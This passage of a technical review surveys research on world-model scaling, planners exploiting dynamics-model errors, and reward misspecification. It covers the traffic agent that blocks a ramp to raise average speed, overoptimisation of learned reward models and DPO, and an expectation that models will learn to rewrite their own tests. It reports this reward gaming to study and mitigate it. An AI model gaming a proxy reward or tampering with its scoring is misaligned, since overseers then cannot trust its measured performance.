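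Planning improved too. The planner receives a picture of the finished task and searches for actions whose predicted result comes closest to it. In a simulated kitchen, models could move the arm to a target after about 10²⁰ operations and do so while holding an object after about 3 × 10²⁰. None could push an object towards a target until about 10²². On a real robot arm, the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded in 60% of attempts to grasp an object, 30% of attempts to lift one and 21% of attempts to pick one up and place it elsewhere. The 8-billion-parameter model succeeded in 67%, 50% and 27%. Smaller models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object.

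Other studies found smaller gains. *μ₀* (2026) tests a world model that predicts three-dimensional motion during an interaction. With a 2.59-billion-parameter model, training on the full data set instead of 5% of it reduced the eight-step error only from 0.134 to 0.127. Increasing the model from 342 million to 2.59 billion parameters with the full data set reduced it from 0.143 to 0.127. *Neural Scaling Laws for Learning-based Identification of Nonlinear Systems* (2025) finds that models of simple physical systems need a minimum amount of data before they do better than guessing. After that, the error falls smoothly, but in one spring system the trend changed at around 10,000 data points. A curve fitted to small data sets may therefore mispredict the error for larger ones.

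Capacity can also hurt when data are scarce. In *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, Kim (2026) trained world models on 100,000 recorded transitions from each of 26 Atari games, about two hours of play per game. When each game had its own model, larger models predicted some games better and others worse. When models were trained on all 26 games together, larger ones did better on every game once they were big enough to fit the training data closely. Each joint model had 26 times as much data, so this fits the earlier theoretical result that more capacity helps when data grow with it.

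Kim's setup also contains a small example of claim B. The model predicts only whether the reward is positive, negative or zero, so a policy trained inside it receives the same reward for gaining 100 points as for gaining 10. A larger model would predict the sign of the reward more reliably, but the policy's reward would still not depend on the size of the gain.

### When better prediction does not improve control

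Lambert and colleagues tested whether models that predict better also control better, using a correct reward function throughout. They trained 1,000 models for balancing a pole on a moving cart and 2,400 for making a two-legged "half-cheetah" run, both standard simulated tasks. They compared each model's likelihood, the probability it assigned to the recorded next states, with the reward a planner earned using it.

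The relationship between a model's likelihood and the reward it earned depended on the data used to measure likelihood. On recordings of expert behaviour, models with higher likelihood tended to earn more reward, though with many exceptions. On data spread over the whole range of possible states, there was no clear trend. This makes sense because balancing a pole involves only a small part of that range. A model can raise its average likelihood by predicting a falling pole more accurately, but that is of little use to a controller that keeps the pole upright.

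During training on the cart-and-pole task, the planner's reward peaked and then declined while the model's error on held-out data was still slowly falling. Stopping at the lowest prediction error would therefore have produced a worse controller than stopping when reward peaked.

Lambert and colleagues took a good model of the cart and pole and searched for small changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would reduce the planner's reward without reducing likelihood. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. The altered model produced nearly the same plans as the original, except at one moment when a slightly different prediction changed the outcome. This shows that a model with high likelihood can still lead to bad control, but because ordinary training does not search for harmful errors, it gives little evidence of how often that happens. They also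 gave more weight to transitions near the best known path, which helped when there were few data but requires knowing the best path in advance.

Newer studies have similar findings with larger models and longer predictions. *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026) compares the planning success of models with similar five-step prediction errors. In one comparison, one model did worse than the other on a cube task and better on two other tasks. *DeepJEPA* (2026) runs the same network up to four times per prediction to test whether the extra computation helps. On an arm-reaching task, success was 84.0% with one pass, 82.0% with two, 83.3% with three and 82.7% with four. Each figure comes from 150 attempts, so these differences could easily be chance, but there is no sign of improvement.

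In the robotics experiments, some larger models also planned worse. With the original training on two-step predictions, reward was only weakly related to compute when an obstacle blocked the arm's direct path, and a 300-million-parameter model outperformed one with a billion. After the change to ten-step predictions and sharper images, reward rose predictably with compute. Zholus and colleagues attribute the earlier failure to the mismatch between short predictions in training and long ones in planning. This is encouraging for claim A, since a better training target restored the benefit of scale.

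Pearce and colleagues suggest that earlier reports of a weak link between prediction error and control performance came from models that trained repeatedly on the same limited data and overfitted. They reanalysed results from Atari and the dungeon game NetHack, where models never trained on the same data twice, and found correlations between loss and return stronger than −0.94 in every game. However, those models imitated skilled players and did not plan, so there was no search that could select actions on which the model was wrong.

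The link between error and control also depends on how much the models differ. The robotics models differ in training compute by a factor of several thousand, so the worst ones predict the arm's motion very poorly. Across such a range, lower error goes with better control. Lambert and colleagues compared similar models, where control depends more on which mistakes a model makes. A developer can reasonably expect better control from increasing data and compute a hundredfold, but may gain little or nothing from picking the most accurate of ten similar models.

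### Model exploitation and its remedies

A planner can amplify errors in the dynamics model much as it amplifies errors in the objective, because the plan with the highest predicted return tends to be one whose return the model overestimates. The earlier noisy-score example also applies here, with X as the dynamics model's error.

Dynamics errors can cause reward errors. A reward model is trained on real states, but in imagined rollouts it scores states that the dynamics model predicts. If some of these could never occur, such as a house that is hot while losing heat faster than the heaters supply it, the reward model has had no training on them and may score them highly. Timor and colleagues cite Talvitie's earlier work on learning a reward function for such flawed predictions.

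One remedy is to keep simulated runs short. Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO) trains a policy on short simulated runs that start from states the agent has actually visited. *Understanding Latent-Dimension Scaling in Dynamical-System Learning through Spectral Reliability* (2026) describes this as a way to limit the accumulation of error. The benefit can be large in unstable systems. In the earlier example, the error could reach 39 °C after 24 steps but is at most about 0.74 °C after 5. However, short runs miss later consequences, so some planners add a learned estimate of the return from the last predicted state onwards. That estimate can also be wrong.

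Another remedy, used in MBPO, is an *ensemble*, a group of models trained separately on the same task. Averaging their predictions helps because when a plan exploits one model's error, the others may predict an ordinary return for it. If five models had independent errors, averaging would cut the error variance to a fifth. In the noisy-score example, the best of 1,000 plans would then have a true return of 2.96 instead of 2.29, and the prediction would overstate it by 0.59 instead of 2.29. In practice the gain is smaller, because models trained on the same data tend to make the same errors, especially where there are no data.

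Lambert and colleagues compared single models and ensembles on the cart-and-pole task. Networks that predicted a single next state did not reach full performance, even in an ensemble. Networks that predicted a probability distribution did better, both alone and in an ensemble, but eventually overfitted. In this simple task, the kind of prediction seems to have mattered more than the number of models.

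*Pessimism* means subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each plan's predicted return. Suppose an ordinary heating plan has a predicted return of 9 and an uncertainty of 0.5, while an unusual plan has a predicted return of 12 and an uncertainty of 5. A plain planner chooses the unusual plan, though its true return may be only 7. A pessimistic planner compares 8.5 with 7 and chooses the ordinary plan.

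The method has a simple guarantee. Let Ĵ(π) be the predicted return of a policy, J(π) its true return and u(π) a penalty at least as large as the prediction error. If π̂ is the policy with the highest value of Ĵ − u, then for any other policy π,

J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − u(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π) − u(π) ≥ J(π) − 2u(π).

The chosen policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy whose consequences the model predicts well. Large errors elsewhere don't matter, provided the penalty there is large enough. Without the penalty, a single badly overestimated policy can lead the planner to a bad choice. A reliable u is hard to find. Designers often use the disagreement within an ensemble, which is too small when all the models make the same mistake.

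None of these remedies corrects the objective, although pessimism may hide a flaw in it for a while. A pessimistic planner avoids unfamiliar extremes, including those that a flawed proxy would reward. As data accumulate, the uncertainty shrinks, and so does the penalty for it. In the earlier example of moving heating to the afternoon, a pessimistic planner might move only a harmless 5 kilowatt-hours while the estimate of how well the walls hold heat is uncertain, then move 12 once the estimate is precise.

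### How acting corrects an exploited prediction

Unlike exploitation of the reward, model exploitation leads the planner to collect data that can correct the error it exploited. Suppose a controller can choose among three heating plans whose true returns are 10, 8 and 6, but its model predicts 7, 8 and 12. The controller chooses the third plan and gets 6. The recorded transitions show that the house did not behave as predicted, and when the controller retrains its model on them, the predicted return for that plan drops to about 6. It then chooses the second plan and gets the predicted return of 8.

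Now suppose that the dynamics model is perfect, but the proxy reward gives the third plan 12 points when its true value is 6. The controller chooses this plan, the house behaves exactly as predicted, and the proxy return is 12. Because the result matches the prediction, the controller repeats the plan every day. Retraining on the new transitions increases the model's confidence that the plan will earn 12 proxy points.

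Correcting dynamics errors also has limits. In the example with the wrong model, the controller never tries the first plan, which is the best, because the model underestimates it. Always choosing the plan with the highest prediction tests overestimates but not underestimates, so learners need some exploration too. The correction comes only after the bad plan has been carried out, which is acceptable if the result is a chilly evening but not if a robot breaks itself. Finally, the model must be able to represent the new transitions, and a few surprising ones may have little effect among 100,000 ordinary ones.

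Retraining also differs from replanning. In the simulated-kitchen tests, Zholus and colleagues had the robot replan after every action, which compensates for errors, as it did in the Indiana house. But replanning doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model will make the same wrong prediction when the situation comes up again.

### Offline training

In *offline* training, the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. The policy may practise for millions of simulated steps, but the same model simulates all of them. If the model wrongly predicts that the agent can walk through a wall, every simulated attempt succeeds, and training reinforces the attempt. More policy training then has much the same effect as optimising a wrong reward more strongly. Predicted return keeps rising while true return may fall, and the agent collects no new data during training that could reveal the error.

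Offline training can still work well if the recordings cover what a good policy needs. Kim trained Atari policies entirely inside world models built from fixed recordings, then tested them in the real games. The median score over the 26 games was 0.770, where 0 is random play and 1 is the expert that produced the recordings. Kim used expert recordings because random play never reaches the later stages of games such as *Frostbite* and *Qbert*, and would give the model no data about them. The result therefore comes from favourable data, and the remaining shortfall relative to the expert could come from model exploitation, ordinary prediction errors or the simplified reward.

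Because of the coverage problem described earlier, more recordings from the same source may not help an offline agent much. If a developer instead runs the trained policy in the real environment and retrains on the results, offline training becomes a slow version of the loop that corrected the heating controller's model.

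## Experiments with fixed wrong rewards and more capable agents

Testing claim C requires keeping a wrong reward fixed while the agent becomes more capable. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt did this systematically in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), which remains the main controlled study of the question.

### Nine proxy rewards in four simulators

Pan and colleagues used a traffic simulator in which automated cars drive among simulated human drivers, and a COVID-19 simulator in which the agent sets the level of social distancing. They also used a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes, for whom the agent chooses insulin doses, and Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane along a river and shoots at enemies.

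For each simulator, the researchers wrote a true reward and one to four flawed proxies. The agents learned by *model-free* reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error without learning to predict the next state. During training, the agents received only the proxy reward. The researchers then scored them on the true reward as well.

The study measures capability by the number of parameters in the policy network, the number of training steps, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. Parameter count varied by two to four orders of magnitude. The table shows how true reward changed as the networks grew.

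| Simulator and true goal | Flaw in the proxy | Class | Did true reward fall? | Sharp transition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: short commutes, smooth driving | Too little weight on acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
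| COVID: low health, economic and political costs | Too little weight on health | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | No political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Diabetes: low cost of care | Health risk replaces cost | Ontological | Yes | No |
| Riverraid: points with smooth flying | Too little weight on smoothness | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Extra penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |

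True reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of these it fell sharply at some network size. Only one of the four misweighted proxies caused a fall, while three of the four ontological proxies and the one scope error did. This fits the earlier theoretical point that the form of the flaw matters, but nine cases are too few to establish a pattern. They also cannot be used to estimate how often real proxies fail, because the researchers chose the flaws.

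In one Riverraid case, larger networks earned more proxy reward and more true reward. Learning to fly well presumably helped with both, since an agent that flies badly scores poorly under almost any version of the game's reward. Training time also affects capability. When Pan and colleagues trained a Riverraid agent for longer on the proxy that gave too little weight to smoothness, both rewards rose at first, but then the true reward fell. A proxy that looks safe as networks grow can therefore still cause harm with longer training.

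### The car that stops merging

The clearest case of a sharp fall involves cars joining a highway from a ramp. The designer wants short commutes, but the proxy rewards a similar-sounding goal, the average speed of all the cars. The automated car merged into the traffic when it was controlled by smaller networks, but with larger ones it stopped on the ramp and stayed there.

A made-up example shows why stopping pays. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and one automated car is on the ramp. If it merges, the others have to slow down to make room, and all ten drive at 20 metres per second. If it stops, the other nine drive at 25. The average speed is then

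(9 × 25 + 0)/10 = 22.5,

so the proxy reward rises. Now suppose each car has 2 kilometres to travel. If the car merges, every trip takes 100 seconds. If it stops, nine trips take 80 seconds, but the tenth car never arrives. Even if the simulation ends after 10 minutes and counts its trip as 600 seconds, the average commute is 132 seconds.

Average speed and commute time diverge because speed cannot fall below zero. Once a car has stopped, leaving it there for another hour does not reduce the average speed further, but it adds an hour to that car's commute. In ordinary traffic this difference hardly matters, because drivers don't stop on ramps indefinitely.

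Pan and colleagues call such a change a *phase transition*, in which the agent's behaviour changes qualitatively at some level of capability and its true reward drops sharply. A developer who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen a car that merged normally, and extrapolating from those tests would have given little warning of the larger network's behaviour. The researchers therefore also proposed a test for monitoring methods, in which a detector must recognise abnormal behaviour in a policy, and supplied several simple detectors as a starting point.

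A transition can look sharp or gradual depending partly on what a researcher plots. If larger networks are merely more likely to discover that stopping earns more of the misspecified reward, the average true reward over many training runs may fall gradually as network size increases, even though each agent either merges or stops. The average would help a researcher estimate the risk that an agent will stop, but someone who deploys a single agent gets only one of the two behaviours.

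Wang and colleagues expect that as large models become more capable, they will go from exploiting superficial features, such as longer answers, to rewriting the tests that score them. The cars could change their score only by driving, so their transition shows a new use of ordinary actions rather than tampering with the scoring.

### Better observation in the COVID simulator

The COVID experiment on observation quality comes closest to testing whether better information about the world can do harm. The agent sees test results rather than the true number of infections, and Pan and colleagues improved its information by randomly testing a larger share of the population. The proxy reward counted infections and the severity of social distancing but omitted political cost. As testing increased, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell slightly.

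This result is weaker evidence for claim C than it may appear. According to claim C, a more capable agent does harm because it gets better at maximising the proxy. Here the proxy gap widened because the true reward fell. The proxy reward did not clearly rise, so better maximisation of the proxy doesn't explain the fall.

One possible explanation is that many policies earn similar proxy rewards but have very different political costs. The proxy doesn't favor those with lower political costs, so a change in observations could shift the agent from one policy to another almost by accident. Better testing might also have let the agent respond more closely to changes in infections, causing more political friction. The outcome measures alone don't distinguish these explanations from chance.

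The omitted term, political cost, was evidently meant to matter in the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* describes a version of the simulator in which the true reward gives political cost a weight of 10, the same as infections, and the level of social distancing a weight of 0.1. The terms have different units, so these weights don't measure their relative importance.

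Better observation, here through more testing, gives the agent a more accurate estimate of its current state, while a better dynamics model lets it predict more accurately what will happen next if it tightens or relaxes the rules. A planner needs both, and improving one could affect its behaviour differently from improving the other.

Pan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they made the traffic agent's actions more precise by rounding its chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of a smaller and smaller step. The proxy reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell. In both experiments, the harm came without a visible gain in proxy reward, so a developer watching only the proxy would have had no sign that the agent had changed.

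### How much true reward the agents lose

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) returned to three of these simulators and measured the losses over five training runs, each from a different random starting point (seed). They compared a policy trained on the proxy with an ordinary *base policy*, such as a standard model of human driving in the traffic simulator. They also compared it with a policy trained on the true reward, which an experimenter can provide but a designer normally can't. The table gives the median true reward of each policy.

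| Simulator | Base policy | Trained on true reward | Trained on proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −0.93 | −57.38 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −2.65 | −29.57 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −43.4 | −599.0 |

In the traffic simulator, training on the right reward improved the base policy by 1.35, and training on the wrong one worsened it by 55.1, about 41 times as much. The loss from the wrong reward was about 18 times the gain from the right one in the diabetes simulator and 1.8 times in the pandemic simulator.

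The policy trained on the true reward serves as a control, showing that the learning method could find a good policy in each simulator. The proxy-trained agents therefore did poorly because of their reward rather than because the learner was too weak. The traffic agents also repeated the earlier exploit of blocking the ramp. However, the comparison does not repeat Pan and colleagues' main experiment, because it does not vary network size or the other measures of capability.

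In the diabetes simulator, Pan and colleagues treated the cost of care as the true goal and health risk as the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues later reversed these roles, making patient health the true goal and using a proxy that prioritises saving money on insulin. True reward fell in both versions, so health and cost are each a poor substitute for the other when an agent optimises only one of them.

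Small effects are also hard to detect with only five runs. In the pandemic simulator, the true reward of the proxy-trained policy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 6.86. If two versions of an agent both varied this much, the difference between their average rewards would have a 95% margin of error of about 10 points with five runs each, and about 4.4 points with twenty. The policies in the testing experiment may have varied less, but confirming a slight fall in true reward in a simulator like this one takes many runs.

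### The same proxies under less pressure

Laidlaw and colleagues also varied how strongly they optimised the same proxies. They trained on the proxy reward minus a penalty for departing from the base policy, and tried many penalty sizes. A larger penalty reduces optimisation pressure without changing the reward function, the simulator or the learner.

How well a penalty worked depended on what it measured. Developers of language models usually penalise changes in the probabilities of individual actions, but in the pandemic and diabetes simulators this never clearly improved on the base policy. Giving slightly less insulin at each step is a small change in action, but over many steps it can take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on changes in how often the policy visits each state accounts for this shift.

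With the best setting of this second kind of penalty, true reward rose above the base policy's in all three simulators. Compared with the improvement from training on the true reward, the gain was about 84% as large in traffic, 86% in the diabetes simulator, and only about 21% in the pandemic simulator. The penalty prevented the damage in every case, but it provided no information about the political cost that the pandemic agent's reward omitted.

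A short argument explains why restraint works. Measure both rewards in units of their standard deviation under the base policy, and let r be the correlation between them there. The true reward then equals

r × proxy + √(1−r²) × rest,

where the rest is uncorrelated with the proxy under the base policy. Suppose a new policy raises the average proxy reward by a. The first term contributes ra to the true reward, but the rest may get worse. How much worse depends on how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* derives the resulting guarantee,

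change in true reward ≥ ra − √(1−r²) × √(χ² − a²).

The χ² divergence is zero when both policies visit every state and take every action equally often, and it grows quickly when the new policy spends time where the base policy rarely goes. With r = 0.8, a = 1.5 and χ² = 4, the true reward must improve by at least 0.41. If the agent gets the same proxy gain by moving further from the base policy, so that χ² is 9, the guarantee allows the true reward to fall by 0.36. The formula does not apply to a policy that goes where the base policy never went. Agreement between the proxy and true rewards on old behaviour therefore provides little assurance about new behaviour, just as a dynamics model's accuracy on its training data provides little assurance about situations the data doesn't cover.

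These results support a limited version of claim C. The same wrong reward can help at moderate optimization pressure and do severe harm at high pressure. The helpful range is difficult to find without the true reward, which Laidlaw and colleagues used to choose the best penalty. The 2026 study instead chose its settings by their worst-case results over all true rewards with a given correlation to the proxy.

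In its traffic and pandemic tests, the study evaluated finished policies on 1,000 possible true rewards at each level of correlation. On average the base policy did worst at every level, so cautious optimisation of a wrong reward was better than no optimisation. The test favours optimisation somewhat, because every sampled reward had a positive correlation with the proxy. The original method still visited states the base policy never reached, because the network that measures divergence had not been trained for long enough. Training that network more thoroughly reduced these visits and improved the worst-case results.

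### From model-free agents to planners

None of these agents planned with a learned dynamics model. They trained in the same simulator that later scored them, so errors in a learned model cannot explain the falls in true reward. The experiments therefore isolate the effect of the wrong reward, but they do not show whether the same effect occurs in model-based control.

A larger policy network can represent more complicated behaviour, and a better dynamics model can predict the results of more complicated plans. Either may let a system find an action with high proxy reward that a weaker system would miss. In the highway example, a planner that correctly predicts how other cars react would discover that stopping on the ramp raises their speed.

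But a model trained on recordings of human driving would have the coverage problem described earlier, because people almost never park on a ramp. The model might wrongly predict that stopping slows everyone down, and the planner would then merge until exploration corrected the mistake.

A model-free agent learns from the rewards of whole runs, while a planner may look only a few seconds ahead and miss a loophole that yields reward only after a minute. A more accurate model would not help the planner find the loophole unless the planner also looked further ahead. The experiments on policy networks can't show how often a better dynamics model would lead to the harmful plan.

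The use of simulators also limits how far the results apply to the real world. A real driver stuck on a ramp would complain, and a health official would probably notice the political backlash to a lockdown. Pan and colleagues kept each proxy fixed throughout training, which is necessary for measuring its effect but rules out the corrections people might make in practice.

### Wrong models and wrong rewards together

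*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) compares the two kinds of error mathematically. It defines a dynamics model as exploitable if, under the same reward function, one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real world. Skalse and colleagues apply the same test to proxy rewards, but they hold the world fixed and change the reward.

When a dynamics model is exploitable because it ranks two policies the wrong way round, a wrong reward can always produce the same ranking in the real world, by rewarding whatever the worse policy does more often than the better one. Dynamics errors can't always reproduce the effect of a wrong reward. For example, if the reward depends only on the action and none of the policies takes the state into account, a wrong reward can still favour the wrong action, but errors in predicting the next state don't change how the policies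 rank.

The paper proves that almost any imperfect model is exploitable when an agent can choose from a large continuous range of policies, just as almost any imperfect proxy is hackable. When the set of policies is finite, a useful unhackable proxy is guaranteed to exist, except, as the paper points out in a correction to this result, when the policies' visit counts all lie on one line. The paper finds no similar guarantee for dynamics models. It therefore adopts a looser definition that tolerates small disagreements, and uses Lobel and Parr's bound to calculate how long a planning horizon can be before larger disagreements become possible.

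These experiments vary one error at a time. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* treats a faulty reward model as analogous to a faulty simulator and proposes the same remedy for both, which is to train the model to withstand the policy that will exploit it. For a reward model, this training relies on human data, so it still requires information about the objective.

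Dynamics-model error and reward misspecification can interact, because a model may rank every plan correctly under the true reward but not under the proxy. For example, a model that predicts temperature perfectly and energy use badly is safe for a planner that optimizes only comfort, but not for one that optimizes only energy use. Testing the model with one reward therefore does not show how well it will work with another.

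There appears to be no published experiment that varies both dynamics-model quality and a systematic reward error, although one could easily have been missed. Existing studies cover parts of the comparison. Lambert and colleagues varied the dynamics model with a correct reward, and Liebeskind and colleagues varied the comfort weight with an accurate model. Timor and colleagues let both errors vary but used correct reward labels.

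A direct test could use a simulator, such as the highway one, with the same planner in every condition. The experimenter would train dynamics models on, for example, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 transitions, and include the simulator itself as a perfect model. The planner would then use each model with the true reward and with several fixed proxy rewards. The training data sets should all have the same coverage, so that they differ only in size.

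Suppose the experiment produced these true returns:

| Dynamics model | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on little data | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Trained on much data | 90 | 65 | 40 |

The loss from the wrong objective grows as the model improves, from 10 to 25 with proxy A and from 10 to 50 with proxy B. Despite the larger loss, the better model still helps people under proxy A, but it harms them under proxy B. Only the column for the true reward shows how much a better model should have helped.

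The experimenter would also compare the planner's predicted proxy return with the proxy return it received, to distinguish model exploitation from a faulty objective. Repeating the experiment with longer searches and planning horizons would separate the effect of better predictions from that of stronger optimisation.

Some models should make optimistic errors and others pessimistic errors of the same average size, since a pessimistic error can protect people from a bad proxy. Ideally, engineers who have not seen the results should write the proxies while trying to write a good reward.

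## Experiments with reward models learned from preferences

In the experiments described so far, the wrong reward stayed the same however much the agent learned. Developers of language models usually train a reward model on people's judgements instead, so collecting more judgements should improve the objective.

The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A *reward model*, usually a language model altered to output a single score, learns to predict their choices. Researchers mostly assume that the probability of a choice depends on the difference between the scores, according to the Bradley–Terry model,

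P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))),

where r is the score. An answer that scores one point more than another should then win 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Developers then optimise a policy to write answers with high scores.

### A large model in place of human judges

Testing whether higher scores mean better answers would require people to judge many answers at every level of optimisation, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter *gold reward model*. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, then optimised a policy for a proxy's score and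 measured the gold score of its answers. Because the gold score counts as the true reward in this experiment, they could measure true performance as often as they liked.

They applied optimisation pressure in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. The policy itself doesn't change, but the selected answers follow a different distribution from its ordinary ones, and the KL divergence between the two is

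log n − (n−1)/n.

Choosing the best of 10 answers gives a divergence of 1.4 nats from the starting policy. This rises to 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 and 10 nats for the best of 60,000. Researchers often limit how far optimisation may go by capping this divergence at a budget K.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 candidates, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Scores for a single prompt vary erratically like this, but averages over many prompts follow a smooth curve.

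### How the gold score rises and falls

The average gold score first rose and then fell as optimisation continued. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score, measured from that of the starting policy, with

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. A larger α means faster gains at the start, and a larger β means that those gains turn into losses sooner. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000 well. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

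Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 in the best-of-n formula. The gold score is 0.90 with 10 candidates, peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 (where d = α/2β = 2.5), and falls to 1.16 with 60,000. It returns to zero only at about 200 billion candidates, so even well past the peak the selected answers are still much better than the policy's ordinary ones. Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further, because without a penalty the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

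The fall in the gold score shows that the proxy's errors are not just independent, light-tailed noise. With such noise, the gold score would keep rising, as in the earlier example of a noisy score. Gao and colleagues attribute some of the shortfall in α to noise, and β mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy that learned from moderately long answers that longer is better may give high scores to extremely long ones.

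KL divergence is a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, because reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence both to raise the gold score and to lower it. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

### Larger reward models, more labels and KL penalties

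Larger proxies withstood more optimisation. For best-of-n sampling, α and β both changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted all sizes, and only β decreased as the proxy grew. In the example above, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.16 raises the peak from 1.25 to 1.56 and moves it from about 1,400 candidates to about 47,000.

More comparisons also raised the gold score and narrowed the proxy gap, but only beyond a minimum of about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a prediction loss of 0.693. Repeating the same comparisons helped little. The loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, but 0.655 after a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons. Data size affected α and β less regularly than model size did, and Gao and colleagues gave no formula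 for its effect.

The researchers also tried adding a KL penalty. At a given distance from the starting policy, it raised proxy scores but not gold scores, which widened the gap between them. For the gold score, the penalty therefore worked like stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings, but it fits later experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, in which penalising changes in action probabilities helped little in two of three simulators.

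Collecting new labels as the policy changes should help more. If developers divide the distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model before each, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts a gold score higher by

βd log k.

New labels would help the reward model in the same way that new transitions helped an exploited dynamics model, because they cover the answers the policy has started to give. Gao and colleagues derived this gain by assuming that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the distances are additive, but they did not test it.

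### Larger policies did not overoptimise more

If claim C holds in its simplest form, a more capable policy should exploit a flawed reward model more. Gao and colleagues tested this by optimising policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy gained less gold score from optimisation because its answers were better to begin with. The two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and their proxy gaps were nearly equal. Results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter proxy.

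This seems to conflict with the traffic experiment of Pan and colleagues, in which only the larger networks learned to stop on the ramp. That is possibly because their larger networks found a strategy that the smaller ones had missed, whereas both language models could presumably already write the kinds of answer that the proxy overrates. In best-of-n sampling, a larger policy also does not increase the amount of search, since the proxy still picks from n answers. In reinforcement learning, the 6-billion-parameter policy moved less far from its starting point in the same number of steps.

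In this experiment by Gao and colleagues, the proxy gap depended on the reward model and on how far optimisation went, and hardly at all on the size of the policy. They suggest that training on a reward resembles Bayesian updating, with the starting policy as the prior, so a larger policy only provides a better prior. They tested just two policy sizes, but the result is still evidence against using an agent's size as a stand-in for optimisation pressure.

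### Training on preferences without a reward model

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. For a KL penalty of weight λ, the best policy π is proportional to π₀e^(r/λ), where π₀ is the starting policy. Rearranging this gives

r = λ log(π/π₀) + a constant for each prompt,

so every policy implies a reward. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy itself until its implied reward predicts people's choices, and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, do the same with other loss functions.

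Overoptimisation still occurs when the reward model is removed. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using all three methods and seven penalty weights. They measured each model's win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred its summary to the one in the data set. As the penalty weakened, the win rate typically rose and then fell. Under weak penalties, most models did best within the first quarter of a single pass over the data, then got worse. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, although a parabola in d fitted about as well.

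The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest model did so less, and hardly at all with IPO. This is consistent with the earlier result on policy size, because here the same network acts as both policy and reward model, so making it larger also improves the reward model.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to preferences that leave the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the first two are equally likely to begin with. If the data contain two comparisons between those two answers and each wins once, DPO's loss is lowest when they remain equally likely. The policy can meet this condition by giving each of them half the probability, or by giving nearly all of it to the third answer, which nobody has judged, and splitting the rest equally. In a small simulated task with a single recorded preference, all three methods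 moved probability to sequences outside the data. Among models of the same size, the accuracy of the implied reward had no clear relation to the win rate, so predicting preferences well does not prevent the problem.

### What ten times as many comparisons buy

Gao and colleagues left open how the best achievable gold score depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose an answer, which is that the achievable gain grows roughly as

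√min{log M, K}

for M comparisons and a KL budget of K.

They derive it in a simplified world with a large stock of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p, so p stands for how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. Someone picks M pairs to compare without knowing the rewards or the future prompt. The starting policy knows nothing about the rewards and earns the average. In this world, no policy can beat that average by more than

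σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

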